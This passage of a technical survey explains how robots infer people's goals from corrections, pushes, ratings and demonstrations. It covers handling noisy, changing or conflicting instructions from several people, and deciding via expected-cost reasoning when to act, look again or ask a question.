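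This was more a demonstration than a fair comparison, since one of COACH's inventors did all the training and knew how to get the best out of it. Under COACH's rule, a teacher who gives a small positive mark to mean "just about acceptable" will strengthen a habit that she merely tolerates. Jeon and colleagues' framework can also treat feedback as relative, so that a bad mark means the robot did worse than the person expected. The robot then has to estimate what she expects as well as what she wants.

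*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examines how people's corrections depend on the robot's competence and on how easy its movements are to read. This also matters for current models like π0.7. If the annotators who score training data become stricter as robots improve, a 4 out of 5 from an early batch and a 4 from a late one describe different performances, but the network will treat them as the same.

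### Learning from a push

Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring while a person pushes it, then returns to its planned path when she lets go. The woman with the laptop would have to hold the arm away or keep pushing it. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) instead use the push to revise the robot's goal during the task.

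They describe a path ξ by a few features Φ(ξ), such as its length, the cup's height above the table and its closeness to the laptop. The reward is a weighted sum, θ · Φ(ξ), and the robot has to learn the weights θ. When the person pushes, the robot bends its planned path ξ_r smoothly in the direction of the push to get a path ξ_h that she would presumably prefer. It then compares the features of the two paths and shifts the weights by the difference:

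$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

Finally, it plans a new path for the rest of the task. In a simulation, the robot learned to keep clear of a laptop after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path at each push, without learning weights, needed more. The learning rule follows from the same exponential model of choice, with simplifications that make it fast enough to run during a movement. One simplification is that the robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights, so it has no measure of its uncertainty and no basis for deciding to ask.

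In a first study, ten people pushed on a seven-jointed robot arm to correct the way it was carrying a cup. They pushed less hard and for less time when the arm learned from their pushes than when it sprang back. They rated how well it understood what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7 when it learned and 1.7 when it didn't. But they didn't find the learning arm any more predictable, and one participant said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to put it into "another mode".

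A push rarely changes just one thing. Someone who presses the arm down to bring the cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup, because the arm's seven joints move together and nobody can steer them all precisely by hand. The update rule can't distinguish the intended change from the accidental one, so the robot learns to carry the cup lower but also learns that tilting it is fine. The person then has to correct the robot again to stop it from tilting the cup.

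As a remedy, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the robot assume each push is about a single feature, find the feature that changed the most, and update only its weight. If a push changes the height by 0.4 and the tilt by 0.1, the robot learns about height and ignores the tilt. The person can still correct the tilt with a later push. In simulation, the new rule and the original did equally well when corrections were perfect. When the simulated person tended to pull the cup towards herself by accident, she had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps with the original rule and 3.56 with the new one.

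The results with real people were mixed. Twelve people corrected an arm that carried the cup too high in one task, and both too high and at the wrong angle in the other. Updating one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction in both tasks, and to better final weights when both features were wrong. When only the height was wrong, it protected the cup's angle but learned the height less well than the original rule did. This may be because the robot learns from an accidental tilt and ignores the intended change in height when the tilt is larger. People used about the same amount of time and force with both versions.

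Both studies were small, and nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds. Losey and colleagues also told their participants what the robot should do and showed them the desired path. The experiments therefore show how well a push conveys a goal the person already knows. Conditions in a home are harder, because people may work out what they want only as they watch the robot get it wrong. Researchers are still revising how robots should interpret corrections. For example, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats corrections as preferences that involve time.

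### When the robot has the wrong model of the person

All these methods assume something about how people behave, and if that assumption is wrong, the robot may learn the wrong goal. Lowering β only partly protects against this. Suppose the woman doesn't mind where the coffee goes and pushes the arm because it blocks her view of the screen. After one push, a cautious robot with β = 0.5 puts the chance that she is worried about the laptop at only 0.59, but after ten such pushes it puts it at 0.97. Random slips tend to cancel out over time, but a low β only slows the buildup of errors that always point the same way.

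In that example, the true reason isn't among the robot's hypotheses. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this problem, because the robot assumes that one of its hypotheses is correct and only estimates which one. If its only features were the cup's height, the cup's angle and the length of the path, it would have to explain every push in terms of those.

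The robot's model of how people choose can also be wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that the biases did far less damage than assuming the wrong bias did. For example, a short-sighted person might walk to a small reward nearby because she can't see the large one further off. A robot that knows she is short-sighted can allow for it, but one that assumes she considered both rewards will conclude that the small one is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

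No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the goal a robot infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study this for robots that learn from demonstrations. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They measure the error in the goal by the squared distance between the true reward parameters θ* and the robot's estimate.

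Hong and colleagues first show that when actions can vary continuously, a robot can get a person's goal badly wrong even if its model of the person is almost exactly right. For any set of demonstrations and any model, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as one likes in every situation, but whose goal the robot misjudges. The error is more than half the largest that the range of possible goals allows. They construct such a person by changing the model's behaviour only in a very narrow range around the exact actions in the recording. This hardly changes overall behaviour, but it affects all the actions the robot learned from.

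Real people are unlikely to be odd in exactly the places where the robot happened to record them. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if a change in the reward makes an action less attractive, more of the same change can't make it attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. With this condition, the expected error in the goal has a ceiling:

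$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

Here π* is how the person really behaves, π̃ is the robot's model of her, and *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the model's error halves the ceiling. However, Hong and colleagues show with an example that the condition can fail even in simple navigation problems. When it fails, the guarantee no longer applies.

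Hong and colleagues' experiments were encouraging. In small grid worlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident about their control. In *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, they simulated people with false beliefs about the controls. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred goal. The researchers then recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A robot that assumed these players were near-perfect pilots misjudged where they were trying to land. The estimate improved as the researchers moved the model closer to the players' real behaviour, with no sign of a sudden failure.

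The *Lunar Lander* experiment was much simpler than a robot's work in a kitchen. Its goal was a single number, the position of the pad, and the "real" player was a network trained to imitate all ten people at once. The theory also assumes that enough data would identify the goal uniquely. It limits the error in the reward function but not the harm that error can cause, and Hong and colleagues note that a small error can have large effects in a new environment.

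Another reply is to let the robot learn how each person teaches. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a robot that sorts screws into short and long ones after a person points to a short one. She may have picked any short screw, or deliberately picked the longest one that still counts as short. In the second case her choice almost fixes the boundary, while in the first it says only that the boundary lies somewhere above. The robot keeps a joint belief about the boundary θ and her teaching style φ, and updates both after each action *u* in situation *x*:

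$$b_{t+1}(\theta,\varphi) \propto b_t(\theta,\varphi)\,P(u_t \mid x_t,\theta,\varphi)$$

Across 100,000 simulated users, this robot made fewer mistakes than robots that assumed everyone taught in the same style. It still did better over time when 90% of users taught in one way, even though it had started out treating both ways as equally common. But every simulated user taught in one of the two ways the robot considered, and real users may not. A similar approach can estimate how reliable a person is when their feedback contradicts itself.

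Jeon and colleagues' framework depends on a model of the person. They warn that if that model is wrong, the robot may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. For safety-critical systems, they suggest that designers may need to fix some constraints in advance. For example, a rule against carrying open cups over electronics would protect the laptop however the robot interpreted the pushes.

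## Inconsistent instructions: error, change of mind or disagreement

On Monday someone tells a kitchen robot to put the cups on the top shelf, and on Tuesday someone tells it to keep them off the top shelf. The methods in the last section mostly treat such a contradiction as noise around one goal, but it could have at least four other causes.

If the speaker slipped and said "top" instead of "bottom", there is still one goal, and the robot should give any single order less weight. If the speaker has changed their mind, Monday's order is out of date and the robot should drop it. Both orders can also be correct if they depend on a condition nobody mentioned, which the robot then has to find. Perhaps the cups go on the top shelf except when small children are visiting. If two people want different things, each may be reliable, and more feedback from either won't help the robot decide whom to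 follow. Finally, the speaker may care about something the robot can't represent. Someone who wants wet cups left out to dry will seem to give random orders to a robot that can't tell whether a cup is wet. More orders won't help that robot until it can represent wetness.

A robot that dismisses a change of mind as noise will keep acting on a wish the person no longer has. Treating every slip as a change of mind is also a problem, because the robot will then follow each mistake.

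Different kinds of teaching can also contradict each other. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) point out that a robot's built-in reward function may conflict with its teacher's instructions, and that teachers make mistakes. They add that earlier researchers who had robots work out what people's signals mean hadn't investigated what happens when the instructions are wrong.

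### Six yeses and four noes

Suppose people have asked the robot to tidy the kitchen ten times. Each time, it asked whether to put the cups on the top shelf, and it got six yeses and four noes. If these are noisy answers with a 60% chance of "yes" each time, the probability of this exact sequence of answers is 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.0012.

The robot then checks who gave each answer. All six yeses came from Ana and all four noes from her young son Ben, who can't reach the top shelf. If Ana wants the cups on that shelf and Ben doesn't, and each gives the intended answer 95% of the time, the probability of these ten answers is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, about 500 times higher. A change of mind would explain the answers equally well if all the yeses came before the noes.

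| Explanation | Pattern it needs | Probability of the ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, noisy answers | None | 0.0012 |
| A rule about who is asking | Ana always "yes", Ben always "no" | 0.60 |
| A change of mind | Six yeses, then four noes | 0.60 |

If Ana gave the first six answers, the record fits both the rule and the change of mind. Asking her one more question would help tell them apart, because the rule predicts that she will still say yes.

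A robot that examines enough circumstances will find one that matches the answers by coincidence. Suppose it starts with even odds between noise and some rule, and divides the probability of a rule equally among 50 circumstances, such as the time of day, the colour of the cup and the person asking. The rule about Ana and Ben is then only about ten times as probable as noise, not 500 times. Asking Ben again would be a good test, since the chance of another "no" is 95% under the rule and 40% under noise. A "no" would raise the odds in favour of the rule to about 24 to 1, and a "yes" would lower them to slightly below even.

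Even a perfect rule doesn't determine whether Ana and Ben disagree. If each was talking about their own cups, the robot can satisfy both by using two shelves. If they meant the same cups, knowing exactly what each person wants isn't enough for the robot to decide what to do.

### Estimating how reliable a person is

If the answers really are noisy, the robot's conclusion depends heavily on β, the reliability it assumes in the formula for how people choose. Suppose the right answer is worth 1 to the person and the wrong answer 0. Six yeses and four noes then favour the top shelf by odds of e^(2β) to 1. With β = 5, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so an almost even split makes the robot practically certain. With β = 1, they are 7.4 to 1. For a person who gives the right answer 60% of the time, β is about 0.4 and the odds are only about 2.2 to 1.

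Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, propose measuring β instead of assuming it. They give a person a known goal r′, ask for feedback as if the person wanted that goal, and record the choices c₁, c₂ and so on. The estimate is the β that makes those choices most likely:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_i \Big[\beta\, r'(c_i) - \log \sum_{c} e^{\beta r'(c)}\Big]$$

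The robot then uses this value to interpret the person's feedback about goals it doesn't know. In simulated grid worlds, after 20 calibration responses, the robot learned new goals about as well as if it had known the true β. A robot that always assumed β = 1 did significantly worse when the simulated people made many mistakes.

Overestimating reliability did more harm than underestimating it. If a person never makes a mistake, the true goal remains one of the best explanations of their choices at any β. But each mistake makes the true goal look less likely, by a factor that grows exponentially with β. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring toward a low β, which leaves the robot less certain about the goal.

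The same person can also be reliable with one kind of feedback and unreliable with another. In a small user study, seven people gave comparisons and demonstrations for five goals. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request.

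How the robot words a question can matter as much as who answers it. When Yu and colleagues showed people the recording in which the robot dropped its cup, raters disagreed much less if the question was about something they could see. The standard deviation averaged 28.3 points for their ratings and 15.6 for their estimates of how far the task had got.

Calibration requires people to pretend to have goals they don't have, and few people will want to spend long doing that. A single number, β, also can't describe every kind of error. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moment of an experience, but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

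*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) describes a method that doesn't require an estimate of reliability. It turns each piece of feedback into a penalty on the robot's possible actions, then adjusts the policy slightly. The method assumes that following the feedback would close at least a fraction α of the gap between the robot's action and the teacher's ideal. If the robot's route is 10 points worse than the ideal and the suggested route is only 5 points worse, α is 0.5. Under this and some technical assumptions, the robot's total shortfall after T steps grows no faster than √T/α, so the average per step shrinks towards zero even with a poor teacher. The paper tests the method on a simulated race car with programmed teachers, including one designed to keep the car away from doors. The guarantee doesn't cover disagreement between teachers, because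 feedback that brings the robot closer to Ana's ideal may take it further from Ben's.

### When none of the robot's goals fits

A low estimate of β, the person's apparent reliability, can mean that the person is careless or that the robot is considering the wrong goals. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot infers β together with the goal θ, just as Losey and O'Malley's robot inferred a person's goal and teaching style together. If one of the robot's goals explains the input well, that goal gets a high probability together with a high β. If the most likely β is below a chosen threshold for every goal, the robot concludes that it may be considering the wrong goals.

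Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right goal and a high apparent reliability. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the apparent reliability was low for every goal.

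The method failed when a known feature could also explain behavior that was due to the missing one. From another starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed well clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Demonstrations that passed near the laptop would have corrected this. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with a richer set of goals can more easily fit a wrong explanation to an input, and may need much more feedback before it detects that something is missing.

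For pushes during a movement, the full calculation is too slow, so they use a shortcut. The robot works out the smallest push *u*\* that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push *u*:

$$\hat\beta \propto \frac{1}{\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2}$$

Suppose someone pushes with a strength of 5, and a push of 4.9 in the best direction would have lowered the cup by the same amount. The squares of the two strengths differ by about 1, so the person was probably trying to change the cup's height. If a push of 3 would have been enough, the squares differ by 16 and the estimated reliability is about a sixteenth as high. In that case, the person was probably trying to do something else, such as hold the cup upright, and lowered it by accident.

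The robot turns this estimate into a probability that it understands the push, and scales its learning accordingly, from no update at a probability of zero to a full update at one. In a study with another twelve people, this robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β when the corrections concerned something it couldn't represent, and did no worse when it could represent the reason for the correction. But the method only kept the robot from learning the wrong lesson, and someone still had to teach it the right one.

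Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask when it can't explain an input, and that a robot doing its own task near a person may dismiss the correction and carry on. It is sensible for the second robot not to learn from the correction, but its arm should still yield to the push, since the person may be moving it away from a cat.

Calibration could help distinguish a careless teacher from a missing goal. If Ana answers consistently about things the robot understands but seemingly at random about cups, the problem is probably the robot's idea of what matters about cups. If her answers are equally erratic about everything, noise is the better explanation.

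### When the person has changed their mind

The usual way to allow for a change of mind is to give recent feedback more weight. Losey and O'Malley suggest a forgetting factor for people whose way of teaching changes, and the same idea works for changing goals. One version raises the old belief to a power γ between 0 and 1 before updating it on the person's latest answer *u*:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)^{\gamma}\, P(u_t \mid \theta)$$

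With γ = 0.8, an answer keeps 80% of its original weight after one more answer and 64% after two. Suppose β = 1 and the six yeses came before the four noes. A robot that gives old answers full weight favours the top shelf by 7.4 to 1, while a robot with γ = 0.8 favours keeping the cups off it by 4.2 to 1.

After 20 further answers, an old answer keeps only about 1% of its original weight. That is reasonable for a preference about cups but dangerous for "never heat food in plastic", which a person may say only once. The robot should therefore store prohibitions separately and drop them only when someone withdraws them. Forgetting quickly also makes the robot easier to mislead, because four mistaken answers in a row would have the same effect as a change of mind.

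Schmittle and colleagues mention an earlier method that gives feedback more weight if it is consistent with what the person said before. This filters out slips, but when someone changes their mind, the robot gives the least weight to the new feedback, which matters most. Asking "Should I keep the cups somewhere else from now on?" after the second contradiction would settle the matter more quickly than weighting the feedback.

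A learned habit can also resist correction because of how the robot updates its policy. Under COACH, the rating method described earlier, the effect of a rating depends on how likely the robot already was to take the action. In a standard policy with two options, a negative rating for an action the robot takes 99% of the time changes the underlying preference only a fiftieth as much as a negative rating for one it takes half the time. Najar and colleagues predict that this would make an established habit harder for a teacher to undo, but they left the comparison for future work.

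People also change their minds while the robot is moving. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), which presents a model for controlling robot arms, reports that earlier versions often carried on with the old action after the order changed if the gripper was already close to an object. In demonstrations of the new model, the robot drifted briefly towards its previous target and then turned to the new one. In another test, the right hand was already at a green cup when the order changed to picking up an orange cup with the left, and the robot switched with little hesitation. Following the latest order is right in these cases, provided that both orders come from the same person.

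### When demonstrations conflict

Suppose two people show a robot how to get past a chair. One steers left (−1) and the other steers right (+1). A policy that minimises the average squared error will choose the mean, 0, and drive into the chair, because the average squared error is 1 for going straight and 2 for going either left or right.

A policy can avoid this by representing both routes as separate options. A mixture density network, for example, outputs several possible movements μ_k, each with its own probability w_k and spread σ_k:

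$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_k w_k(o)\; \mathcal{N}\big(a;\, \mu_k(o), \sigma_k^2(o)\big)$$

The robot picks one option, so it goes left or right but not straight ahead. It also has to stick with its choice, because if it picks again at every step, it may start on the left and swerve right halfway round. Policies that output a whole stretch of movement at once reduce this problem, but they can still change route between stretches.

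In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) found that keeping both options was often not enough when a new teacher added only a few demonstrations. They tested a mixture network on two simulated tasks, with four sets of added demonstrations each, and it beat the standard policy in only three of the eight cases. They argue that the retrained policy follows the original teacher for most of the movement, then briefly copies the new one, which can ruin the attempt. In one simulated task, placing a square nut on a peg, 50 more demonstrations from the original teacher raised the success rate from 38.7% to 54.3%, while 50 from another person lowered it to 27.3%.

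Their remedy is to steer new teachers towards the style the robot already knows. They train five networks on the original demonstrations. If the five agree about what to do in a situation *s*, the situation is familiar, and if they disagree by more than a threshold η, it is new. The compatibility of a new action *a* is

$$M = \begin{cases} 1 - \min\left(\dfrac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s) - a)^2}{\lambda},\, 1\right) & \text{if } s \text{ is familiar} \\ 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is new} \end{cases}$$

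where λ sets how large a difference counts as completely incompatible. A new teacher can therefore do anything in a situation the robot hasn't seen, but has to follow the existing style elsewhere.

In the user study, guided teachers first watched five examples of the robot's existing behaviour. As they demonstrated, a light turned green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of a demonstration was completely incompatible, the system rejected it and showed the teacher the three worst stretches next to a compatible example. Unguided teachers only practised the controls. The table gives the robot's success rate after training on each kind of demonstration.

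| Task | Participants | Original data only | With unguided additions | With guided additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a round nut on a peg (simulated) | 16 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Put a hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 4 | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Slide a fried egg onto a plate (real arm) | 4 | 60% | 30% | 85% |

The damage was clearest in the egg task. The original teacher tipped the pan forward, but some newcomers tilted it sideways, and a robot trained on both moved sideways and forward before failing. Five guided demonstrations per person reversed the loss. Practice may explain some of that gain, because participants in the hammer and egg tasks always gave their unguided demonstrations first. Only the nut study assigned people to one condition at random, and its improvement was much smaller. Filtering the unguided demonstrations afterwards hardly helped in either simulated task,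 which suggests that teachers need guidance while they are demonstrating.

This approach treats the first teacher's way as correct. That does no harm if people pick their route to a nut without thinking, but Gandhi and colleagues give the example of someone who pours the milk before the cereal. If the first teacher poured the cereal first, the system would push everyone else to do the same. When the difference matters to people, the policy should take the user's identity as an input, so that it can learn one way for Ana and another for Ben. This applies the earlier rule about who is asking, and it doesn't work when Ana and Ben share a bowl, because the robot can pour in only one order.

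### When two people give conflicting orders

Most work on adapting robots to people assumes one user. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) explains that adding another is hard because the robot can no longer treat one person's values as the definition of success. It has to learn each person's values and then resolve the conflicts between them. The paper suggests using a hierarchy of control or ownership to do this. The main candidate rules for resolving such conflicts all fail in some ordinary situations.

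A robot that follows the latest order needs no knowledge of the household. But if Ana and Ben disagree about where the cups go, it will move the cups back and forth for as long as the two keep giving orders. Following the most specific order works for "put the dishes away" and "leave the blue bowl out", because the second is an exception to the first. But if the speakers disagree, either can override the other by giving a more detailed order.

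Giving priority to the person with more authority is quick and predictable, but it goes wrong when the other person knows more, as when a child points out that the baby's milk is too hot. Authority is also limited to certain subjects. A nurse may decide when a patient takes a tablet, but not what the patient watches on television. Giving priority to the owner works well for letters and laptops but badly for a shared sofa, and the robot has to know who owns what. A vote between two people can easily end in a tie, and voting ignores how much each person has at stake. Three people who want music shouldn't automatically outvote one who is trying to sleep.

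The robot can also bring the conflict to the people involved. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of robots' social skills in the home, requires the robot to handle a conflict between residents instead of carrying out one side's request. In one example, a resident has asked for scissors, and someone else picks up the only pair just before the robot gets there. The robot is supposed to tell that person who asked for them. The robot must also follow household rules it received earlier and find a way to carry out a new request without breaking them. However, talking takes time, so it works poorly if the conflict is about a pan that is already burning. It also works poorly if one of the people is out, and it may favour the more forceful speaker.

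Some systems leave the choice of response to a language model. *COMMET* (2025) describes a home robot that treats an order from another person during a task as one of four kinds of conflict. GPT-4o picks from a list of possible solutions based on the user's predicted preferences and the urgency of the situation. This is flexible, but it effectively gives the user priority, because the robot accommodates the other person's wishes only as far as the user would want it to.

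Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, make the weighing explicit. Each option starts with a score τ between 0 and 1, and people's reasons support or attack it. The robot adds up the strengths of the supporting reasons and subtracts those of the attacking ones to get E. The option's final strength is

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0 \\[2ex] \tau - \tau\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \le 0 \end{cases}$$

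Suppose the top shelf starts at 0.5. Ana's reason for it, that the cups are safe there, has a strength of 0.8, and Ben's reason against it, that he can't reach, has a strength of 0.6. So E is 0.2, and the option rises to 0.52. The robot then sees Ben climbing onto the counter to get a cup, which counts as another reason against the shelf, with a strength of 0.9. E falls to −0.7 and the option to 0.34.

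With this method, the robot can explain its decision by listing the reasons, and can revise it when the situation changes. But someone has to decide that Ana's reason is worth 0.8 and Ben's 0.6, and that choice still depends on who should have more authority. Civit and colleagues illustrate the method with a single case, in which a robot mediates between a caregiver and a care recipient during a test of frailty, and examine how the starting scores affect the outcome. This shows how the method works, but not whether families or patients would accept the robot's decisions.

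Robots usually treat an order to stop differently from other instructions, obeying it whoever gives it, even if somebody with more authority has just told them to continue. This is because a needless stop does less harm than ignoring a justified order to stop. If the first does 1 unit of harm and the second does 100, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance that the order is justified exceeds about 1%. An order from a guest or a child can easily meet that threshold, because they may have seen something that the others missed. Stopping also allows the robot to carry out either person's wishes afterwards. In some cases, however, stopping immediately may be more dangerous, such as when a robot is holding a pan of hot oil over someone's lap.

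A robot can obey a stop without drawing a firm lesson from it. Ghosal and colleagues treat a stop as a noisy choice of the best moment to end the movement. If a startled guest presses the button, the robot should halt at once but only slightly change its idea of what the household wants. Restarting needs a stricter rule than stopping, because Ben's stop protects nobody if Ana can immediately restart the robot without finding out why he stopped it.

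## Deciding whether to act, ask or hand over control

A robot that is unsure what a person wants, or whether it can do the task, can act on the most likely interpretation, look again, ask a question, ask a person to take over and steer it through the difficult part, or stop.

Planners built on large models don't necessarily choose well among these options. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (2026) tested one such planner in situations where the evidence was ambiguous and waiting was as acceptable as helping. The planner picked something up in 45.6% of cases when it worked only from changes in the scene, 61.1% when a person made an explicit request, and 73.3% when the request was implicit. A request seems to make the planner more likely to act, even when the evidence for any particular action is weak, which is a reason to work out the downsides of each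 option explicitly.

### What a question is worth

Suppose someone asks the robot for the plastic bowl. There are two white bowls on the counter, one plastic and one enamelled steel, and the robot is 95% sure that the left one is plastic. If it takes the left bowl, its expected loss is the chance of error, *p*, times the cost of a mistake, *C*. If it asks first and the answer is always right, it pays only the cost of the question, *c*. It should therefore ask when

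$$p\,C > c$$

Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of error, and we assign a loss of 2 to asking a question, on an arbitrary scale. If the bowl is going into a cupboard, the loss from a mistake might be 10. The expected loss from acting is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the robot should act. If the bowl is going into the microwave, the loss from a mistake might be 200. The expected loss from acting is then 10, so the robot should ask. The robot is equally unsure in both cases, but a mistake with the microwave is more dangerous. At this error rate, asking is better when the loss from a mistake is more than 40.

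Answers can also be wrong, because people misspeak and robots mishear them. If 2% of answers are wrong, asking about the microwave still leaves an expected loss of 0.02 × 200 = 4. The answer reduces the expected loss from 10 to 4, and this reduction of 6 is well above the penalty of 2 for asking.

| Where the bowl is going | Act at once | Ask, answers always right | Ask, 2% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
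| Cupboard (a mistake costs 10) | 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Microwave (a mistake costs 200) | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The same reasoning works for any number of goals and answers. If L\* is the expected cost of the robot's best guess now, and L\*_y is the expected cost of its best guess after hearing answer *y*, the question is worth

$$L^* - \sum_y P(y)\, L^*_y$$

and the robot should ask if this exceeds *c*. An answer has value only if it could change what the robot does. If more than 5% of answers were wrong, the robot would still favour the left bowl after hearing that the right one was plastic, so a single answer would be worth nothing.

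With 2% of answers wrong, the two possible replies leave the robot in very different positions. If the person confirms the left bowl, the chance of error drops to about 0.1%. If the person says it is the right one, the robot has to weigh its own strong impression against an answer that is occasionally wrong, and there is a 28% chance that the answer is the mistake. With 200 at stake, it should check again. Asking once, acting on "left" and double-checking "right" lowers the total expected cost from 6 to about 2.6. (This assumes that the error was a slip or a mishearing. Someone who has mixed up the bowls will give the same wrong answer twice.)

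The rule is only as reliable as the estimates it uses. An overconfident robot may put its chance of being wrong at 5% when the true figure is 20%, so researchers have developed statistical guarantees for such estimates. How disruptive a question is also varies, since interrupting someone on the phone is worse than asking someone who is standing at the counter.

### When one question leads to another

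The plan for double-checking shows that the value of a question depends on what the robot will do after each answer. The usual model for such problems is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot doesn't know the person's goal *g*, so it keeps a belief *b(g)* and updates it after every observation *o*, such as a word or a gesture. It then chooses the action with the best total of immediate reward and future value:

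$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[\sum_g b(g)\,R(a,g) + \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\,V(b')\Big]$$

Here *b′* is the robot's belief after it takes action *a* and observes *o*. Asking has a negative immediate reward, so it is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to lead to a belief from which the robot can do much better.

In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, Whitney, Rosen and colleagues (2017) applied this model to a robot that hands people objects from a table. At each step, the robot could pick an object and end the exchange, point at one and ask "this one?", or wait for the person to say or do more. It earned 10 points for picking the right object and lost 12.5 for picking the wrong one, 6 for asking and 1 for waiting. Whitney and colleagues started from how many seconds each action takes, then tuned the values in simulations and a small pilot study.

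These rewards imply much the same rule as the bowl example. Picking the wrong object is 22.5 points worse than picking the right one. If two candidates remain and the person's answer would be reliable, asking is better than picking when the chance of picking the wrong object is above 6/22.5, or about 27%. Waiting may be better than either if the person is likely to point again.

The robot compared the person's words with a list of words for each object and measured the direction of their arm. It assumed that a "yes" or "no" to its question was right 99% of the time and that people's pointing was off by about 0.15 radians (9 degrees). Solving the problem exactly would have taken too long, so the robot planned two steps ahead and sampled ten possible observations for each action.

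In the user study, 16 people each made 54 requests. The table held two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons, so a name alone never identified the object. For half of the participants, the objects were 45 cm apart and the person stood 1.2 m away. For the other half, they were 15 cm apart and the person stood 3.2 m away. At 3.2 m, a pointing error of 9 degrees misses by nearly half a metre, so pointing couldn't reliably separate neighbouring objects. Everyone used three versions of the robot. The first never asked questions, the second always asked at least one question and kept asking until it was 95% confident, and the third followed the POMDP.

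Whitney and colleagues found that when the objects were close together, the POMDP robot was 11.1% more accurate than the one that never asked, and not significantly slower. It was also about a second faster than the robot that always asked. When the objects were far apart, all three versions were more than 97% accurate, but the POMDP robot was 3.28 seconds faster per request than the one that always asked.

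With the objects close together, the robot that always asked was slightly less accurate on average than the POMDP robot, although the researchers had expected it to be the most accurate. The difference could be chance, but they repeatedly saw a likely cause. Each extra question gave the speech recogniser another opportunity to fail, often by mistaking "yes" for "hand". The robot that never asked occasionally waited for more information while the person, who had no idea that it needed any, waited for the robot.

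Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, so robots today should probably ask a little more often. A more lasting limitation is that the model assumes the person wants one of the six objects and won't change their mind. It also gives every wrong object the same penalty, which is reasonable for spoons but not for medicines.

### Looking before asking

The robot with the two white bowls is missing a fact about the scene that it may be able to find out by looking again. Suppose another look costs 0.5 and gives the wrong result 10% of the time. If the left bowl then looks like steel, the robot will still be 68% sure that it is plastic. The robot would therefore choose the same bowl whatever the look showed, but it can use the result to decide whether to ask first. If it acts when the look supports its guess and asks when it doesn't, the total expected cost is about 2.3, slightly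 lower than with the best plan that uses only questions. The person has to answer a question in only 14% of cases.

Liu and Yang's robot is an arm with a camera on its wrist. After each view, a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, decides whether to move the camera, ask a question or select an object. Liu and Yang tested this method in nine situations against three methods that kept the camera still.

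| Method | Right object (out of 9) | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Look, ask or select | 9 | 3 |
| Keep asking about one likely candidate at a time | 7 | 9 |
| Ask the person to choose among visible candidates | 7 | 8 |
| Select immediately | 2 | 0 |

In five of the situations, the robot needed a detail that it couldn't see clearly at first, such as a letter on top of a box or the volume number of a book. It found the right object each time without asking. In two others, the person hadn't said which of three medicines they wanted. The robot couldn't find that out by looking, but by looking before it asked, it learned enough about the boxes to name medicines in its question.

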